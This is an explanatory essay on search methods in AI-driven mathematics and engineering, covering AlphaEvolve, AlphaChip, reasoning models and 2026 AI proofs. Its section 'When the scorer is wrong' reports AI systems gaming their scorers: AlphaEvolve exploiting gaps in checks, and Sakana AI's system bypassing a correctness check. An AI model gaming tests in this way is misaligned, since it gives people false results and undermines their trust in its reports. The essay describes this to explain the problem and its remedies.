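The language model proposes changes worth trying, as AlphaGo's policy proposes moves. Every candidate is a complete program that the scorer can run, so the system doesn't need to estimate the value of an unfinished position. The database keeps programs of different kinds, partly by letting separate populations develop side by side, so that the search doesn't get stuck on variations of one idea.

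*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch as among the first systems built on a language model to get results on open problems. FunSearch found record-size cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines with a few thousand samples from a stronger model.

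*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to search for a program even when the goal is a set of points or a table. First, elegant mathematical objects often have short descriptions as code, so searching among programs steers away from messy objects that almost work. Second, asking a language model for a change is slow, whereas scoring a candidate may take microseconds. AlphaEvolve therefore usually evolves programs that themselves search. Each program gets a time limit of, say, 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the model can lead to millions of fast trials.

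This is how AlphaEvolve reached 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. It started from a standard numerical method for splitting tables into sums and rewrote it in 15 steps, adding random noise to encourage exploration and a penalty that pushed the weights toward whole and half numbers. Methods with fewer than Strassen's 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work on blocks, so they don't help with larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method was the first that works on blocks and improves on Strassen outside special arithmetics such as arithmetic modulo 2. Its weights are complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

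### Sixty-seven problems and one exponent

A method may succeed on one famous problem because that problem happens to suit it. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and they reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on several. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average.

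In one case, three AI systems took a result from discovery to formal proof. The problem was to find the smallest set of points in a finite space that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a slightly better construction in three dimensions, Deep Think, a Gemini system, proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and people had to check it by hand.

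Results also depended heavily on who was using AlphaEvolve. In a related problem, it first found only mediocre constructions. After the team told it that a much better size was possible, but not how to reach it, it found several constructions of that size. Experts in the problem always got better results than non-experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The results therefore came partly from the intelligence of the people who wrote the scorer and the prompt.

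Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding things that current mathematics can already reach, but only with a lot of work combining standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Matrix multiplication soon tested that judgment. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent such that roughly N^ω operations are enough to multiply very large N×N matrices. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.81. For 40 years, every improvement came from one technique, the laser method. Its latest version ends in a numerical problem in which any valid choice of certain parameters proves an upper bound on ω, so the bound is an ideal score for a search system.

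In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) enlarged this problem from about 25,000 parameters to 7 million, wrote a new program to solve it, and used AlphaEvolve to improve the program. The bound on the exponent fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177, and AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40% of the gain. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it to 2.37115924.

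Dupont and colleagues had written in August that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on October 2 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. The proof used a different theory from the laser method. By the end of the month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published an explicit algorithm to go with it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026). On November 24, OpenAI released a second proof, which puts ω at exactly 9/4 and so rules out any further reduction. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. OpenAI's Lean version of the second result covers methods that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide, though Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division does not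 change ω for ordinary and complex numbers.

The drop to 2.25 was about 750 times as large as the one Dupont and colleagues achieved. They searched for the best settings of an existing method, but the argument that produced 2.25 was not a setting of that method. None of this affects practical computing, because ω describes how the number of operations grows for enormous matrices. The 48-multiplication method is also a result about operation counts, and it doesn't mean that a real computer will run faster.

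### Gains on real machines

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computers, where the score is something it pays for. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these results:

| Target | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers | 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity recovered, on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% |
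| FlashAttention, a core routine in many language models | up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | unnecessary bits removed |

The percentages are mostly small, but engineers had already tuned these systems for years, and 0.7% of Google's computers is a large number of machines. The job-assignment rule had been running for over a year by the time of the announcement. It is short enough for people to read, which makes it easier to predict and debug than a neural network doing the same job. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so the gain in training Gemini is a modest case of AI speeding up its own development.

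A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It had also cut the extra data written by Spanner, Google's large database, by 20%. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also improved a neural network that proposes how much power each plant on an electricity grid should generate, raising the share of proposals that satisfied the physical constraints from 14% to over 88%.

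All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't check most of them. The method is easier to check because others have rebuilt it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### When the scorer is wrong

A search for high scores can find ways to get them that the designers overlooked. Scoring well without doing what the designers wanted to measure is called specification gaming. Suppose the task is to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them.

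Georgiev and colleagues ran into this "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments. Some of their scorers tested a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as positivity, at only finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that exploited the gaps. In setups that relied on cheap language models, it also exploited their unreliable answers. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, and a program that exploits a loophole often scores better than one that solves the intended problem.

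Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had a more embarrassing case. In February 2025, it announced that its own evolutionary system had made some programs for AI chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one of the fastest programs wasn't doing the calculation properly. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

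In mathematics, an exact check at the end can close the loophole. AlphaEvolve's scorer rounded the weights of each matrix method before testing it, so a nearly correct answer received no credit. Dupont and colleagues converted their final solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. Google similarly required verification that the rewritten chip circuit still computed the same function.

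A strict scorer can be a poor guide for a search, though. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, gives no credit for a pair that nearly touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. Designers of these searches often need a smooth score to guide the search and a strict test to judge the result, and there is no guarantee that the two agree.

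### The dispute over chip placement

Engineering problems often lack the exact simulator, quick tests and single agreed score that Go has. The longest-running argument about whether search can work without these is over computer chip layout.

A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as units of memory. Their positions affect the chip's wire length, power use and speed. In 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, could lay out a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on all the key measures. AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time, much as a Go player places stones on a board.

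Scoring a chip layout accurately requires other software to place millions of small components and route the wires, which is far too slow to do after every training attempt. AlphaChip therefore trains on a quick proxy score based on factors such as wire length and crowding. It also gets no reward until the layout is complete, which slows its learning.

Critics at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce the results. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck. Annealing generally did better. Google's team replied in 2024 that the critics had not pre-trained the system on other chips, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested it on outdated chips.

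The critics addressed part of this reply in a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which describes training AlphaChip from scratch and also fine-tuning the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024. Annealing still did better, both on the proxy metric and on the power, speed and area of the finished layouts, and used far fewer resources. Defenders had pointed out that Google uses AlphaChip in production for blocks with over 500 macros. The critics tested a design with 532 macros, and annealing produced shorter wires there too, in a fraction of the time.

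The public evidence doesn't show that AlphaChip beats a much older and simpler search method. It may still be useful to Google, whose chip designs outsiders can't test. But using a method in production doesn't show that it is better than the alternatives, and the original claim was about quality.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score a layout either. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists wire length, ease of routing, spacing around the macros, power delivery and electrical properties among the things that make a layout good. It favors learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of specifying it by hand. That may well work, but it again relies on human examples, which AlphaGo Zero did not need.

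### Planning how to make a molecule

Planning how to make a complicated molecule is much more like searching a game tree. Chemists work backward from the molecule. They look for a reaction that would produce it from simpler molecules, then for reactions that would produce those, until they can buy all the remaining molecules. Several reactions might produce the same molecule and only one has to work, but the chemist needs every ingredient of the chosen reaction. This is the same AND/OR structure as a Lean proof, with reactions in place of tactics.

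In 2018, Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller published a planner in *Nature* that searched this tree the way AlphaGo does. They trained a policy network on millions of published reactions to suggest backward steps, and a second network to filter out reactions that were unlikely to work. The planner found routes for almost twice as many molecules as the traditional computer method and was 30 times faster. In a blind comparison, chemists rated its routes about as highly as published ones.

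The planner has no simulator. Its filter network only estimates whether a reaction will work, and it was trained on a literature that seldom reports failures. Small errors add up along a route, so if each of five steps independently has an 80% chance of working, the whole route has about a one in three chance. A longer search can make this worse by finding more routes that look good only because the network is wrong. The blind comparison has the same weakness, because the chemists judged the routes on paper. Finding out whether a route works requires making the molecule, and Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

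## The case for general language models instead of game search

AlphaTensor needed a purpose-built game, AlphaEvolve needs a scorer, and AlphaProof needs problems written in Lean. Many people who build reasoning models think the part of AlphaGo worth keeping is reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, and that the explicit search tree is unnecessary. A language model trained this way chooses what to try next as it writes, so one system can work on any problem that people can state in words.

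In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early account of why a lab might abandon tree search. The team tried Monte Carlo tree search without success. They divided answers into steps and used a value network to guide the search, much as AlphaGo does. But text has far more possible continuations than a game has moves, so the team had to limit the number considered at each point, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The value network was a bigger problem, because half-finished arguments are hard to evaluate and poor evaluations misdirect every step that follows. This was one lab's failure, and AlphaProof shows that tree search can work when Lean checks every step.

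### Learning from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek's alternative was simple. It started with a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to predict text, and gave it problems with known answers. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Each attempt then gets a score:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

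Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Problems therefore have to be near the edge of the model's ability, as they do for the Lean provers.

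In DeepSeek's purest version of this experiment, the model saw no worked solutions during this phase. Its success rate on a 2024 American high school competition still rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers also grew longer, and it re-examined earlier steps more often. DeepSeek had not programmed that habit. Training reinforced it because the model reached the right answer more often when it caught its own mistakes.

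### Searching in writing

A reasoning model asked whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n might try 1, 2 and 3, get the primes 43, 47 and 53, and start on a proof. When the proof stalls, the model might look for values of n that make every term divisible by 41, and then find that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. It would have abandoned one branch and found the answer on another within a single stretch of text.

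| | AlphaGo | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | A point on the board, or a pass | The next token, usually one of 100,000 or more |
| Policy | A network trained on expert games or on search results | The language model itself, trained on human writing and then on rewards |
| Value | A network that estimates who will win | Often no separate part; the model writes its own assessment as it goes |
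| What to explore next | A fixed formula | Whatever the text so far makes likely |
| Stopping rule | Time runs out, and the program plays the most visited move | The model ends its answer or reaches a length limit |

AlphaGo can return to an earlier position exactly as it was, whereas a language model can only write that an idea has failed and carry on with the failed attempt still in the text. The failed attempt often contains a useful clue, but it can also lead the model to persist with a bad idea. If the model wrongly accepts a step, it has nothing like AlphaGo's averaging over thousands of simulations to correct the error.

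Developers can get around part of this by running many attempts in parallel. In 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems in the same competition with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The scoring function works like a value network, except that it scores finished answers. So the first well-known reasoning model already benefited from explicit selection among answers, though not from tree search.

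### Gold in ordinary language

A program can check competition answers because they are numbers, but a proof needs a reader, so for some time it was unclear whether the method would work for proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, they read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and they kept to the students' time limit. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's.

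OpenAI credited its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking, with no method specific to the Olympiad. DeepMind's entry was a little less general. Its model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, and the team had given it a collection of good solutions and some advice on approaching Olympiad problems. Both models failed on the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics, where AlphaProof had also failed.

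According to Fortune (2026), the rapid run of AI results on unsolved problems began that summer. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them, and some found that they could do in a day what used to take weeks or months. By the autumn of 2026, people were using general models on research problems in ways that ranged from a few hours of thinking to teams of thousands.

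### Ten thousand agents on a fluid equation

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, modeled as continuous instead of as separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000.

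OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company worked on the problem using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's staff heard rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved. They assigned groups of agents to all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown.

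One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a breakdown. OpenAI's staff decided Navier–Stokes was now the best target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. The successful group had received this kind of guidance and had around 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

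The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) priced all 300 billion at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates, which would put the Navier–Stokes part at about $6.5 million. The cost of running the internal model may be quite different.

Proving any one of four statements settles the official problem. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Under statements C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inward, growing thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. Near the breakdown, the terms in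 the equations become very large but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

The version of the problem that most specialists care about, whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, is still open. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can never settle this version, because the breakdown disappears when the force does. The idea of building a special force also came from two human researchers, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had laid it out in the preceding years.

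We can still learn a lot about speed from the run. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa approach for about a year, with help from language models, before they proved in August that the Euler equations break down under a force. OpenAI's agents settled the unforced Euler question in about two days, though they had a stronger model and their operators had heard that a solution to something important existed.

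### Three hours or six weeks

Most results have needed far less computing than a team of thousands of models would use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that, for a large set of new theorems the company released on October 6, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) noted in August that ten earlier results, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, cost under $2,000 each in tokens. He added that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent such sums on without success.

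People then developed some of these proofs further in conversation. One of the October results ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would have made prime numbers behave very strangely. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant reformulation by talking the proof through with GPT-6 Astra, and that the undergraduate Kevin Barreto shortened the argument to three pages.

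In scale, Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis falls between an afternoon's thinking and the work of a vast team. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line. A rough timeline that Claude compiled for Alpöge's note runs about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline starts with an idea from OpenAI's October release.

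*用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026), a Chinese-language profile, describes how Alpöge generally works. He picks a problem and a direction, has groups of Claude agents work on it, shows anything promising to outside experts he trusts, and uses their comments to redirect the agents. The output can run to thousands of pages of calculation that even specialists can't follow, so he has another model rewrite it in a form they can discuss.

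For the Riemann hypothesis, he started from a simplified setting in which two different ideas fitted together. One ancestor of the argument is a method by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related problem, counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Suppose there are N points, and someone finds a polynomial of degree d that is zero at every one of them with multiplicity m. (The polynomial (x − 1)³, for example, is zero at 1 with multiplicity 3.) A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so N·m ≤ d, and therefore

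N ≤ d/m

The larger m is, the tighter the limit on N. Mathematicians detect multiplicity with derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute. They tried repeating a theta lift, an operation from number theory, with each repetition standing in for one more zero. For a weighted sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested repeating it about √X times. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that near the end Claude was far ahead of him.

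*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records an independent check of the proof in Lean that finished without errors on November 21. That result doesn't depend on anyone's account of how the proof was produced. The division of labor between the expert and the model is less certain, because the account of it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. According to that participant, the expert chose the direction and the model supplied many of the decisive steps. The work took far more than a single prompt, but it didn't use a hand-written search algorithm.

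### Whether teams of agents bring search back

OpenAI's largest effort looked much like a tree search, which is odd if the tree was unnecessary. Groups explored different branches, and the staff compared their prospects, abandoned some and moved agents to the most promising. AlphaGo used a formula for those decisions, while OpenAI's staff made them with help from Codex.

A record of an earlier Claude project shows the resemblance in more detail. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of zeta zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 more agents, while he mostly sent variations on "keep going".

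Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's reconstruction from the logs, with no human editing, so it is better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. One instance of Claude acted as coordinator and did almost no mathematics. In a written brief, it gave each agent a target, usually forecast the outcome, and required the agent to test the idea on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false, since an argument that worked equally well there had to be wrong. Of the 60 launches, 30 were attempts on the hypothesis that led nowhere or went unused, 13 were of referees and other checkers, and two produced the central ideas.

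This was a form of search, because the coordinator tried several approaches, estimated their prospects and dropped those that failed. But each move was a research project lasting up to several hours, and the results came back as written reports. When a line of play fails in AlphaGo, the only trace is a lower average and a higher visit count. In Claude's search, each failure supplied the next idea, which a score alone could not have done. One agent tried to construct an object whose existence would have proved the hypothesis, but found that the natural candidate had negative directions where it needed only positive ones. Twelve hours later, the coordinator considered whether counting the negative directions could limit the number of zeros off the line. The next agent showed that this count was always zero, which made the plan useless, but it then counted positive directions instead and proved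 that at least half of the zeros are on the line. Another agent improved this to two thirds.

So the claim that the tree could be dropped holds best for the hand-written rules of the search. Branching and selection came back on the hardest problems, with language models and people replacing the formula. It is harder to tell how much the teams help, because OpenAI did not report giving the same number of tokens to agents working independently, which would have shown whether the communication and redirection mattered. The October results suggest that many open problems don't need a team.

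### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenged the other half of the view, that reinforcement learning was the part worth keeping. It compared trained models with the base models they came from. With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better. But when each model had up to hundreds of attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

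For example, suppose training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 20% to 90% but lowers it on problem B from 1% to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10.5%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

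Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, and that it narrowed the range of approaches they tried. DeepMind's team had suspected the same kind of narrowing when it trained AlphaGo's policy network by reinforcement learning.

Later work found conditions under which training can add new abilities. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, with measures to keep its attempts varied. The model learned to solve some problems that its base model failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tasks the range of problems it could solve still narrowed. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used newly invented functions on strings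 of letters, so that the model would not have already read about them. It taught the model each function separately, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to chain more than two, which it did not learn from ordinary training on correct examples.

In another controlled study, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard but within reach. This fits the earlier results fairly well. Short training on problems that a base model can already solve mostly makes it more reliable, while longer training on problems at the edge of its ability can teach it to combine what it knows in new ways.

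For long proofs, it is hard to distinguish drawing out an ability from adding one. Suppose a proof needs 50 good decisions in a row and a base model gets each right half the time. It will succeed about once in 10^15 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per decision, the model will succeed about once in 13. The base model could in principle have produced the same proof, but nobody could have run it long enough to see that happen.

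This kind of training also can't reward a success that never happens. Before November 2026, no attempt at the Riemann hypothesis could have earned a reward for a complete proof, so anything reinforcement learning contributed to the eventual proof came from the model's training on other problems.

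## The objection that science has no fixed search space

In all the successes so far, people gave the system a target: a theorem to prove, an answer to match or a score to raise. Critics argue that finding the right target is a large part of science, and often the hardest part. If so, better search would help people answer more of the questions they have already asked, but not decide what to ask next.

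### Moves, goals and verdicts

Go has defined moves, a defined goal, and an easy way to check whether that goal has been reached. Other kinds of work may not have all three.

| Task | Defined moves? | Defined goal? | Cheap verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, by counting |
| Proving a statement already written in Lean | Yes, any tactic Lean accepts | Yes, no open goals left | Yes, from Lean's kernel |
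| Choosing a problem | Partly, any question someone can state | No | No, its worth may take years to show |
| Inventing a definition | Partly, any definition the current language allows | No | No, it depends on later use |
| Building a theory | No, the theory may bring its own language | No | No |

The lack of a fixed set of moves is the weaker part of the objection. A definition in Lean is a finite string of symbols, so a computer could list all of them in order of length. But the list is useless without a way to tell good definitions from bad ones. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because each one ended in a win or a loss, and nobody knows how to score a program's definitions in the same way.

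### The work that comes before a proof

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes what he considers his second-best result, Theorem 0.5 of a preprint he never submitted to a journal. He knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, the exact statement was easy to write down, and the proof took a few pages. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express.

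That framework came from replacing the axioms of a small subfield, Garside theory, with slightly more general ones. Bessis later used one of the new definitions as the key ingredient in solving a classical problem in his field, and the solution made his reputation. He calls the self who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the earlier self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

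A program like AlphaProof might have proved Theorem 0.5 easily, but nobody could have given it the statement before Bessis had the definitions. This example relies on Bessis's memory of a single theorem, and he grants that research isn't always like that.

Bessis opens his essay with a line from the Fields Medalist William Thurston, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston had learned this partly from his work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. In a 1994 essay, he recalled proving one theorem after another about them. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and he thought one reason was that he had published results without conveying how he thought about them.

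The same complaint arose after an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Stephen Smale had considered important. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes Blumberg, who compares a bare answer to a tablet from Moses that reads "Cancer can be cured." People want to learn something from the answer, and Lean can't check whether they have.

The philosopher Markus Pantsar applied the objection to automated provers in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* (2024). He observed that a prover given a set of axioms could list a million theorems, but very few would interest anyone. A theorem's statement alone also cannot explain why it matters. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is important partly because mathematicians tried to prove it for centuries. Pantsar thought that a neural network might learn to recognize interesting theorems from examples,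 but he doubted that there were enough examples to train one.

### What logic rules out

Even when the statement is fixed, search has limits. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols that a program can check, so a program can try all strings in order of length and eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and we can't conclude from how long it has run that no proof exists.

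A program can search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, as AlphaProof does. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Both searches run forever on those statements. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure, however clever, can tell for every statement whether it has a proof.

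It follows that nobody can calculate in advance how long a proof might have to be. Suppose a computable formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement with n symbols. A program could then determine whether a statement had a proof by checking every string up to that length. Church and Turing proved that no program can do this for every statement, so no such formula exists.

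These limits don't apply to simpler parts of mathematics. Pantsar recounts that in 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure for deciding the truth of any statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Martin Davis programmed it into a vacuum tube computer in 1954, and it proved that the sum of two even numbers is even.

### Thirty choices at each of twenty steps

A proof may exist but take too long to find by checking every possible sequence of steps. If a prover has b choices at each step, there are b^n sequences of n steps. With 30 choices and 20 steps, that is 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 11 trillion years to check them all, roughly 800 times the age of the universe.

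A heuristic that always narrowed the 30 choices to three, including the right one, would leave 3^20 sequences, which the same computer could check in about 3.5 seconds. A lemma can also shorten the search. If someone suggests the right halfway point, the prover can look for two proofs of ten steps each, which means checking 2 × 30^10 sequences and takes about two weeks. The suggestion saves almost all of the 11 trillion years, but somebody has to come up with it. The critics have a point, because good definitions and intermediate claims often make a proof short enough to find.

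If proofs are limited in length, the question is whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always answer this by trying every string up to that length. The question belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems a computer can also solve quickly. Nobody knows whether P equals NP. If it does, and the algorithm for solving NP problems is practical, finding a proof is not much harder than checking one. Gödel raised this possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before computer scientists defined the two classes.

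### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many computer scientists made an assumption about 3-SAT that was stronger than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, including the search for short proofs.

Trying every setting of the n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, faster algorithms might lower c but could not reduce it to zero.

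AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(C·n·log log n/√log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so for large enough puzzles it falls below any fixed fraction of n.

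In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of the method using three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, a program can't count the settings that obey each rule separately and multiply the counts.

The algorithm therefore changes the second rule gradually, by replacing switch 2 in that rule with the blend (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, where T is an adjustable number. Each setting of the switches gets a score for each rule. When T is 0, the score is 1 if the setting obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Multiplying each setting's two scores and adding the products over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T.

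When T is 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3. The puzzle then splits into two independent parts, one with three good settings and the other with one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows a straight line with slope −2, so at T = 0 it is 5, the answer to the original puzzle. In larger puzzles, the total follows a curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from dial positions where the puzzle almost splits into small parts.

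The refutation makes no practical difference to 3-SAT. Dias and Lima calculated that if C were 3, a puzzle would need about 10^126 switches before the algorithm was guaranteed to be faster than checking all the settings. They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof and found that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the guarantee helps only when the number of switches and rules has over a billion binary digits. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

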